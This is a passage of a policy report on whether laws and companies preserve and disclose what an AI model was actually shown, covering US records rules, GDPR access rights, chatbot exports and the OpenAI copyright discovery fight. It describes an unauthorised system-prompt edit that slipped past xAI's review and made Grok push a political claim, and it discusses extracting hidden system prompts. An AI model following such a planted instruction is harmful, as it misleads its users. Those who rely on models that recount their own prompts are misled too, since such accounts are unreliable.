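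The memorandum's test covers what people told the system and what the system did. It does not expressly cover the documents and tool results that the model received in between, which can change the account of what happened. Suppose the furniture maker's supplier had been under US sanctions and the bookkeeper had stated this in the hold. The clerk's request, the full supplier register and the bank's payment record would together suggest that the agent had paid despite a clear warning. Only the model's input would show that the scaffolding had cut off the warning before it reached the model.

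That difference could matter a great deal to the company, because under the memorandum unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors still have to prove whatever knowledge or intent the offence requires. The input record would support the company's claim that nobody meant the payment to go through, unless other records showed that an engineer knew about the cut and left it in place. A reliable account will therefore often need the input, even though the memorandum does not explicitly call for it.

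A copy of the system prompt would not be enough, because the memorandum warns that instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that a program is effective. But prosecutors may give credit to a sensible program that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem early enough to fix and report it. Complete inputs also help a company do this, because it can search them for other payments affected by the same fault.

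A company that keeps its own record can answer the question about zero data retention fairly easily. The question is harder for a company that kept no copy in order to protect its customers' privacy. Robinson lists the treatment of retention choices made to comply with privacy laws as something to watch. Prosecutors will mostly consider the question after something has gone wrong, when a missing conversation is bound to seem important. A company that decides to keep less should therefore write down its reasons when it makes the decision.

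### When a federal agency's prompts become records

Federal agencies must keep records under the Federal Records Act. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives, which oversees this record-keeping, sent agencies guidance on applying the Act to AI, under cover note AC 11.2026 (National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026)). FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* quotes an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the government in May.

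The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt, answer or log may become one if, for example, the agency relies on it in a decision, shares it, brings it into an agency system, or needs it for a legal or business reason.

In one of the guidance's examples, an employee asks an AI platform early questions for a white paper. She has turned on the audit trail, which saves her queries and the results, in case she wants to return to them. Her assignment changes, and she never uses the answers, shares them or saves them in an agency system. The audit trail is probably not a federal record. In the other example, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, extracts that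 person's log and uses it in an investigation, which makes the extracted log a federal record.

The second example shows a weakness in the approach. The log did not become a record until someone decided to investigate, so the investigation depended on the agency having already kept it. If the agency had treated its logs as disposable and deleted them each week, investigators who started a month later would have had nothing to extract.

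Material that stays with an outside company is also less likely to count as a federal record. According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude merely stores, but it may have once someone downloads the information or captures it in an agency system for official use. Commercial AI software is not a federal record unless the agency significantly modifies it. An agency that keeps a prompt for years may therefore have no duty to keep the model that answered it, and replaying the prompt later would depend on whether the host still offers that version.

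An agency may not have to keep AI material for long, even when it is a federal record. A record is transitory if the agency needs it for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, and the agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer needed. A record is intermediary if the agency used it to create another record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists. The final document follows the ordinary schedule for its type, whether or not AI helped to write it.

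Suppose an agency asks a model to summarise 4,000 public comments on a proposed rule and sends the summary to the officials deciding on it. The summary is a federal record, and the agency would normally keep the comments too. But it could probably treat the request sent to the model as an intermediary record and delete it once the summary was finished. If the application had dropped the last 1,500 comments because they did not fit in the context window, a person whose objection was missing from the summary could not establish whether the model had received it.

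Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The guidance limits this, since material that an agency relies on in a decision may well be a record, and an agency has to keep what it needs for legal or business reasons even if its existing policies don't mention it. Employees should arguably also be allowed to discard idle questions, as the law has long let them discard rough notes. But an official who worked from notes can explain the decision afterwards, while a model's later explanation can't replace the input. The criticism therefore seems right where a model's output shaped a decision.

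The National Archives recognises one situation in which prompts are worth keeping as evidence. An agency may decide to require staff who use AI to search for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to save their prompts in the case file, because the agency may later have to describe the search in a sworn statement. The same reasoning would apply to prompts used to summarise public comments.

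Other public bodies require more. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) directs the owners of AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records, so no one has to predict which conversations will matter. In Indiana, work-related AI interactions are public records even when they take place on a private account, according to the Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management*. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* explains that North Carolina officials generally can't destroy public records, including prompts, except under an approved schedule. These rules would preserve what employees typed, but not necessarily any text that software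 added to their prompts.

Even when an agency keeps a record, the public may not be able to read it. Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026) quotes the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, who found no published court decision applying FOIA or a state equivalent to officials' chatbot conversations. Reporters in Washington state obtained such conversations from two cities and found that half of a mayor's letter seeking funds for a Native American tribe had come word for word from ChatGPT. The federal housing department refused a similar request for prompts used in crafting policy, saying they were part of its internal deliberations. *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) reports that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's chatbot use.

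### Police reports in California

California has a more specific rule for police reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) explains that some AI tools draft a report from an officer's body camera audio, which the officer then has to review and finalise. The bill became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The resulting statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, requires any report written even partly with AI to name the program, disclose its use and carry the officer's signature.

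California police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB524* (2025). FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's summary, describes the duty more broadly, as covering every draft. It adds that an audit trail must identify who used the AI, who edited the report, and what video footage, if any, was used to generate it.

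The first draft makes it possible to tell the model's words from the officer's. EFF, a digital rights group, supported the bill because defence lawyers, judges and supervisors could otherwise struggle to tell which parts an officer had written. They can then check the draft against the footage.

Neither the first draft nor the recording is the model's input, which is a transcript made by speech recognition software. Suppose a witness tells an officer, "He did not have a knife", and the first draft states that the man had a knife. The recording proves that the draft is wrong, but the speech recognition software may have dropped the word "not", or the model may have received the correct words and changed their meaning. The transcript would show which error occurred, but SB 524 does not clearly require anyone to keep it. The court can correct this one report without knowing the cause, but the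 police department needs to know the cause to find other reports with the same fault.

The audit trail also only has to identify the footage, not preserve it. If other rules let the department delete the video before it deletes the report, the trail would then point to a file that no longer exists.

### Hiring data in California

California's employment rules come closer to requiring an input record. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep automated-decision system data for four years after the record is created or the employment decision is made, whichever is later. The term covers both the data an employer uses in applying such a system and the data that result from it. The same rule requires employers to keep their selection criteria.

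In the two-column CV example, the extraction software dropped the first-aid certificate from the text the model scored. If the warehouse operator were in California, that text and the job requirements in the prompt would seem to be data used in the decision. With these, an investigator could discover up to four years later that the certificate was missing. A log that met the European drafts might not reveal this.

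The duty applies to records that an employer or another covered organisation has created or received, so an employer may not have to keep extracted text that the software company never sent it. The regulations also treat some agents of an employer as employers, including those that screen applicants for it, so the software company might have to keep the text itself. But the software company may understand the rule differently, and the employer might discover this only after a complaint. Their contract should therefore say who must keep the text.

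Even then, the employer would have the assembled input but not the host's changes to it. The regulations don't expressly require anyone to keep the host's hidden instructions or the exact model version.

### The companies that run the models

Three state laws apply directly to the largest model developers. These developers usually host their own models, so they have the exact input each model received. The laws mainly cover safety plans and incidents.

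California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the state must give the date, why the incident qualifies and a short description, but it doesn't have to include the prompts or other inputs involved. A separate rule requires developers that remove sensitive details from their published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years.

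New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may well ask for a sample of logs, but can't recover inputs that the host deleted after 30 days.

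These laws are meant to address catastrophes, so they reasonably don't require a host to store everyone's conversations. But a developer that has to explain an incident within 72 hours will need the inputs quickly. Requiring it to preserve the affected calls as soon as it discovers an incident would be a small burden and would not affect ordinary conversations.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could fill part of this gap. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before then. As Smalley describes the Accord, companies should have rigorous controls to make sure their technology works as planned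 and to find and fix problems quickly. A host would probably need some record of inputs to do that, but the standards could still leave the details to each company.

The standards may also matter to companies that never signed. The Justice Department's memorandum calls the Accord informative, so a prosecutor might compare another company's controls with those the signatories adopt. If the standards include a rule on preserving inputs after an incident, companies could find it hard to defend not having one.

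### Stockbrokers and their prompt logs

The Securities and Exchange Commission's record-keeping rules, which predate chatbots, require stockbrokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, suggested that firms using generative AI consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. This is advice about supervision and does not extend the three-year rule to every prompt.

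It is still unclear which AI exchanges the older rule covers. An email to a client is a business communication even if a model drafted it, but an employee's question to a chatbot may be closer to an internet search. Lawyers and a records specialist still treated the question as open in a September discussion, *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026).

The word "prompt" is also ambiguous. It can mean either the sentence an employee typed or the whole request that the application sent. Suppose a broker asks an assistant for a fund's annual fee, and the search software retrieves last year's prospectus. A log of only the typed question and the answer would show that the client got the wrong fee, but not that the model had copied it correctly from an outdated document. A firm that follows FINRA's suggestion should log the whole request, which includes the prospectus.

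The table compares what each rule would leave for an investigator. The state laws on frontier developers don't set a retention period for inputs, so the third column gives their reporting deadline or audit duty.

| Rule and who is covered | What they must keep | How long, or by when | Could someone rebuild the received input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department memorandum: companies under federal investigation | Nothing specific, but prosecutors ask for a reliable account | No fixed period | Only if the company chose to keep it |
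| National Archives guidance: federal agencies | AI material that meets the definition of a federal record | Depends on the record; some can go once the final document exists | Rarely |
| Army memorandum: owners of Army AI systems | All user interactions, including prompts and AI content | Under the Army's records rules | Partly; added documents may be missing |
| SB 524: California police | First AI draft and an audit trail identifying the footage | Draft: as long as the official report | No; the transcript and instructions may be missing |
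| Employment regulations: California employers | Data used in or produced by automated decisions, and selection criteria | Four years | Most of the assembled input, if the employer has the extracted text |
| SB 53: frontier developers in California | Unredacted safety information, for five years | Incident report in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| RAISE Act: large frontier developers in New York | No general duty to keep inputs | Incident report in 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |
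| SB 315: large frontier developers in Illinois | No general duty to keep inputs | Annual audits from 2028 | No |
| Securities rules and FINRA advice: stockbrokers | Business communications; prompt and output logs are advisory | At least three years for communications | Only if the firm logs the whole request |
| White House Accord: companies that signed | Control standards not yet issued | Standards due by 31 January 2027 | Depends on the standards |

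## Telling users and the public what a model was shown

Most of these rules give records to prosecutors, regulators and auditors, but chatbot users usually see only the conversation on their screen. A company can tell them more by publishing the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives for every user, by giving a person the input behind a particular answer, or by displaying a notice when software has changed or omitted part of the input. None of these can replace the others. Publishing the bank's system prompt would not have helped the customer who got the wrong deadline, because an old policy and a missing message caused the error.

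### Grok's altered instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics, and Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. It did the same in other conversations for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI's explanation was that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

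Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to make its reviews stricter, set up round-the-clock monitoring and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some political content.

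But xAI did not disclose the text that caused the trouble. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes Grok's own account of the prompt, which included instructions to accept the genocide story as real and to raise it even when answering unrelated questions. That account fits what Grok did, but a language model can invent a plausible prompt.

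xAI's published archive of Grok's system prompts has not always been complete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a system prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the archive. xAI was updating the archive by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when xAI put it into use. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, gives December 2025 as the archive's last update. A reader of the archive can't tell whether it was out of date or xAI had left its prompts unchanged for about six months.

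A published prompt shows what a company chose to release, but it does not prove that a given user's model received that text on a given day. The company may run several versions at once, and the published file may be incomplete even when it is current. For example, xAI's files are templates that software fills in, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

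Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude chat applications since August 2024, with dated revisions. Users can sometimes find out why a model's behaviour changed by comparing these revisions. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and found a long new section against quoting lyrics in the 5.1 prompt. A lawsuit against Anthropic by two music publishers had been in the news only days earlier.

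Anthropic's published prompts leave out much of what its models are shown. *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Willison notes that the collection also excludes Claude Code and tool descriptions. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that was not in its published prompt, the model described further instructions for memory, past chats, search and file creation. This is only the model's account, but it fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

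Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a prompt dated 9 November, lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send to the model during a chat. Anthropic adds one of them, meant for long conversations, to the end of the user's message, so the model can receive a message that the user only partly wrote.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison publish no system prompts for their deployed models. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had the same entries for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI does publish a rule book of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave, but this doesn't show what text a model received. Unofficial collections such as *System Prompts Leaks* contain what their compilers present as the ChatGPT and Gemini prompts, but outsiders have no official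 text to check them against.

Regulators are better placed than users and the public to learn what a model was shown. The EU's Code of Practice commits signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to include the system prompt in the model report they prepare for the Commission's AI Office.

### What a chatbot export contains

Users who want to see the input behind an answer they received can start with the chatbot's export function. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file that can take up to seven days to arrive. The file does not include chats the user has deleted, and people with Business or Enterprise accounts have to go through their organisation.

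Two groups of researchers have studied exports that users requested under EU law and then donated. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used data from 300 people, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 of them in detail. The table combines both papers' descriptions of the exports with the file format documented in Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*.

| Part of the input | In a ChatGPT export | What a reader still can't be sure of |
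|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages, answers and times | Which earlier messages the model received with each question |
| System prompt | The format allows system messages, but neither study mentions OpenAI's instructions | The wording |
| Memory | Each saved entry, linked to the message that led to it | Which entries ChatGPT added to a later input |
| Retrieved passages | The format allows tool messages, which could contain them | Whether the full passages are there |
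| Files | Uploaded and generated files | The extracted text or resized image that the model received |
| Model | A model name | Whether the model behind that name had changed |

Dash and colleagues found 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries and classified only 4% as explicitly requested by the user. ChatGPT had saved the rest without such a request, and 52% of all entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found entries for 766 of more than 1,200 users. An entry proves that ChatGPT saved something about a person, but to explain a strange answer, the person would also need to know whether the entry was in the input for that answer.

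Edited messages can mislead a reader too. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation for a conversion program, explains that when a user edits an earlier message, ChatGPT starts a new branch of the conversation and the export keeps the old branch as well. To rebuild the history behind one answer, a reader has to follow the links back from that answer and ignore the other branches. If a conversation refers to a file that the program can't find in the export, the program inserts a warning.

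In February 2026, Claude's export had separate files for conversations, memories, projects and account details, according to Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*. It stored general memory as a single block of text. If Claude had rewritten that text since a disputed chat, the export might not contain the version the model was shown. Anthropic's *How can I export my Claude data?* explains that exports for members of business plans leave out the contents of uploaded files, so a person who uploaded a contract at work would get the conversation about it without the contract.

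### What the right of access could reach

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to ask a company whether it processes their personal data and to get a copy, whether or not the product has an export button. The company must also tell them the purposes of the processing, the recipients of the data and the planned retention period. It normally has one month to respond.

How much of a model's input the right of access covers is debatable. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) says that access covers only what a person put in, plus metadata, and excludes data that the company observed or derived. That seems too narrow, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the limit to data "provided" by the person belongs to a separate right, data portability. The donated exports also included memories that ChatGPT had written.

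The bank's customer could probably obtain all seven messages, the card statement, the text extracted from it and the result of the card lookup. The system prompt and tool definitions are the same for every customer, so on their own they are not personal data. The passage with the 30-day rule is not personal data either. But the customer could argue that the answer makes no sense without that passage, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a copy can include extracts from documents when someone needs them to exercise their rights effectively.

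The customer should send the request to the bank, because the host normally handles the data on the bank's behalf. The right of access covers only data that still exist, so the customer can't use it to get an input that nobody stored. In a lawsuit, the customer may be able to get documents that an access request doesn't cover.

### Notices that something changed

Exports and access requests help people who already suspect a problem. A notice can alert someone who has no reason to.

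Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what happens when a company doesn't notify users that it is restricting a model's answers. Anthropic openly moved certain cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model, but for some requests about building advanced AI, it limited the quality of the answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the disclosure was in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible.

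Even a perfect input record might not have shown this because, according to Hyrax (2026), the methods included fine-tuning, which changes the model but not its input. Notices should therefore cover changes to the model as well as to its input.

When a safety check blocks a Fable request in Anthropic's applications, the user now normally sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. A user who learns only that the model changed has to guess which file to remove.

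Other common displays show users less than they may assume. A list of sources identifies documents, but often not the passages the model received. In Hagar's experiment, such a list would have omitted the hidden note about the user. A context window meter shows how full the window is, but not what the software has dropped. Claude Code's compaction notice omits the summary. Chat applications could grey out each message that the model no longer receives and link it to any summary that replaced it.

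### The case against disclosure

Companies often treat system prompts as trade secrets. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) described them as the "secret sauce" of chatbots. A prompt can reflect months of testing, and a competitor could copy it in a minute. But Anthropic has published its core prompts for more than two years and still has some of the strongest models. Willison (2025) adds that prompts and tool descriptions are the most useful documentation a service has, so hiding them also hurts its most skilled users.

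A company that fears copying could release each prompt a few months late but publish its hash on the day it goes into use. Anyone could then check that the company had not rewritten the text in the meantime. If xAI's software had published hashes automatically, the 3:15 a.m. edit would have produced a new hash that matched no approved text. The hash would still not prove which users' models received the prompt, and a user who disputes an answer would have to wait for the prompt's release to see its wording.

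The security objection is stronger for some material than for others. In 2024, ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported warnings that attackers might exploit published prompts, but concluded that the threat had not grown significantly. Anthropic defended its hidden limits on Fable 5 by arguing that a hidden safeguard is "harder to probe and work around", which lets the company target it more narrowly. That is a real advantage, since an attacker can learn from a visible block which wording to change. But an honest researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer has no reason to distrust it and may build on it. A company can disclose that it intervened while keeping the exact trigger secret.

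One person's input may also contain another person's data, such as emails in an inbox that an agent has read. The user could usually read those emails anyway. The problem is harder when a company's agent combines several customers' files. The company should then remove the other customers' details before it releases a copy.

Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators access, on request, to material too sensitive to publish. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a company relying on trade secrets to resist an access request about an automated decision must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Restricted access protects secrets well, but an auditor can examine only a few cases, and everyone else has to trust the auditor.

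The last objection is that full disclosure gives users too much to read. Few people would read several thousand words of instructions before asking about a gym payment. Anthropic had technically published the Fable 5 restriction, but the product itself didn't mention it. Companies can answer this objection with a short notice that links to the full record.

### A notice for the bank's customer

The bank could have displayed this under the chatbot's answer on 14 October:

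> This answer is based on messages 3 to 7 of this chat, the text of your two-page card statement, a check of your card (active, no open dispute) and one passage from our disputes policy: "You have 30 days to dispute a card payment" (version 7, March 2025). We left out messages 1 and 2 because the chat had become too long. You can repeat them if they matter. The chatbot also received version 31 of our standing instructions. The company that runs the model may have added its own instructions, which we cannot see. You can open the full texts or ask a member of staff to check this answer.

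The notice is about 110 words long and takes roughly half a minute to read. The customer would learn from it that the model had not received the message about the branch visit, and could repeat it. A customer who had heard about the new 60-day limit might also notice the policy's date and object. One who had not would probably accept the answer, so the notice should also link to the current policy.

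| Part of the notice | Record behind it | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages used and left out | All seven messages and the entry for the removal | Customer |
| Card statement | Original PDF, extracted text and converter version | Customer |
| Card check | The lookup request and its full result | Customer |
| Policy passage | Exact text, document version and position in the input | Customer |
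| Standing instructions | Full text of version 31 and its hash | Customer, except for fraud controls, which only an auditor can read |
| The host's additions | Model version, token counts and any changes the host reported | Customer |
| The whole answer | Final input, with its hash and timestamp | Auditor; customer, without the fraud controls |

Software should fill in the notice from the record, because if the bank asked the model to write it, the model could leave out a passage or invent one. It can also be unclear where a model's account came from. When a user got Grok 4 Heavy to produce what looked like its system prompt, Willison could not rule out that it had searched the web and found the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

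The bank could put most of the notice behind a link, since many customers will never want it. The sentence about the missing messages should appear without a click, because the customer can correct that problem immediately.

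## Preserving and producing input records in court

If the bank's customer isn't satisfied with the notice, they may sue. The record can then help only if it still exists, the customer can get it, and the court accepts it as genuine. The judge or jury then decides how much it proves.

A copyright dispute has tested preservation and disclosure more thoroughly than any case about a wrong answer. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. Other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The cases are now in federal court in New York, where Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides disputes over evidence and District Judge Sidney Stein reviews those decisions.

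### The order to stop deleting chats

In US federal courts, a party must keep relevant evidence once it knows, or should know, that a lawsuit is likely. If it loses irreplaceable electronic data because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable to that party.

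The publishers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was still deleting chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not committed to doing so. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. In a later *Order*, Wang refused to reconsider but left OpenAI free to ask again.

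Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), the judge considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining chats would understate the infringement. But people also delete chats about illnesses and divorces, so the inference needed testing. Wang ordered a comparison, but the lawyers blacked out its results in the public version of a later motion.

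The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI could resume ordinary deletion but had to keep what it had already saved. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) describes a narrower, negotiated arrangement replacing a broad order.

The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order while it was in force. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times, alleged that OpenAI had taken no steps to comply and had kept deleting logs. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

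Part of their dispute concerns data that still exist. OpenAI (2025) explained in a brief that it compresses old conversations for long-term storage, after which it can search only a few details, such as the date. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. The publishers treat this compression as a failure to preserve evidence. That seems too strong, but a company can avoid the argument by keeping an uncompressed index of dates, model versions and document identifiers.

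### Handing over 20 million conversations

The publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill's newsletter, *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025).

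In October 2025, the publishers demanded the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to search it for text from the publishers' articles and hand over only the matches. For the other conversations, it would provide labels from software that classifies how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims. In a sample of 20 million, that would be 200 to 1,200 conversations.

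OpenAI's main objection was privacy. Its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove medical details, confidential source code or trading strategies. OpenAI pointed out that after AOL published search queries from 650,000 unnamed users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them. It also relied on an appeal court's decision that a judge should have limited the disclosure of wiretapped calls to relevant ones. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy objection a pretext for withholding evidence.

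Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million de-identified conversations in November and refused to reconsider in December. The conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the rest were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which relied partly on how many people use ChatGPT for unrelated purposes.

Stein affirmed the orders on 5 January 2026. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judge considered three safeguards adequate: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the court's restrictions on how the parties could use the data. Stein distinguished the wiretap decision because ChatGPT users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that OpenAI also had no right to the least intrusive form of disclosure.

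The ruling on relevance seems right, since OpenAI could hardly rely on ordinary use of ChatGPT while preventing the publishers from examining it. OpenAI's proposal would also have made the publishers depend on its own searches and classifiers. The distinction from wiretaps is less convincing, because people who type a medical question into ChatGPT choose to send it to OpenAI, not to lawyers for a newspaper. A neutral expert could have checked the searches and classifiers against a small random sample, which would have exposed far fewer people.

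On 15 December 2025, before Stein had ruled, OpenAI handed over the sample with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the data "unusable" and questioned how there could be more than a thousand redactions per conversation. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, although it later told the court that preparing 20 million would be slow and costly. The larger copyright question remained open as of 2 November 2026, with the parties waiting for a ruling on whether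 the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

Susskind explains in *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026) that Wang rejected OpenAI's request for logs of the Times's own use of AI. Wang found that the logs were not relevant to the central issue and that the burden would have been excessive even if they were. Wang estimated that reviewing the more than 80,000 entries would take the Times over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million.

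Susskind concludes that courts are treating AI data like other electronic evidence. Lawyers should therefore ask clients which AI tools they use, including meeting notetakers that run in the background. When they tell clients to preserve evidence, they should explicitly mention chat histories. For an application like the bank's, that instruction should also cover system prompts, retrieved passages and the document index, because an employee told only to save "the chats" could leave them out.

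### Did the logs contain the received input?

OpenAI's brief describes each conversation in the sample as several pairs of prompts and outputs, which is close to the visible conversation. The logs sometimes contained more, since the publishers searched them for evidence that ChatGPT had retrieved their articles from the web while answering. But neither the brief nor the partly redacted sanctions motion describes the logs as containing system prompts, saved memories, tool definitions or a record of what the software had cut.

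The public filings therefore don't establish that anyone could rebuild the input the model received from these logs. Even OpenAI might struggle to identify everything in the logs, since its lawyers wrote in March 2025 that it did not have documentation explaining all the fields. An outside expert who finds a field called "context" would need to know whether the model received its contents or the software only stored them.

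According to the publishers, the additional 88 million logs had no retrieval data. They also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. That is at least 1.7 million conversations, or nearly 9% of the sample, which the motion rounds up to 10%. The publishers argue that the replacements made conversations with retrieval less common in the sample. Redactions of the publishers' names and web domains made the rest harder to search.

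These gaps matter less for much of a copyright case than for a dispute about a wrong answer. If ChatGPT printed three paragraphs of an article, the output itself is evidence of copying. But an investigator needs the input to find out whether the paragraphs came from the model's training or from a web page it had just received.

OpenAI has needed input records too. The Times's complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind those examples. The prompts matter because a model that reproduces an article in response to an ordinary question is a bigger problem for publishers than one that does so only after someone pastes in the opening paragraphs.

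Protecting users' privacy can conflict with producing complete records. In a November letter, OpenAI (2025) contrasted its 20 million conversations with the 5 million prompt-output pairs that Anthropic had offered in another case. Separate pairs reveal less about each user, but they leave out the earlier messages that the model may have received with each prompt.

### Chat histories in other cases

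The Washington Post reviewed public court records in August 2026 and found chatbot conversations cited in 12 cases over the previous two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The real number is probably higher because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

A teenager sued social media companies, alleging that their platforms had contributed to addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained the teenager's ChatGPT history, which included a question about the father's remark on a possible million-dollar settlement. A lawyer for the teenager said the messages did not affect the outcome. In another case, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The user pleaded guilty in August and received eight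 years' probation.

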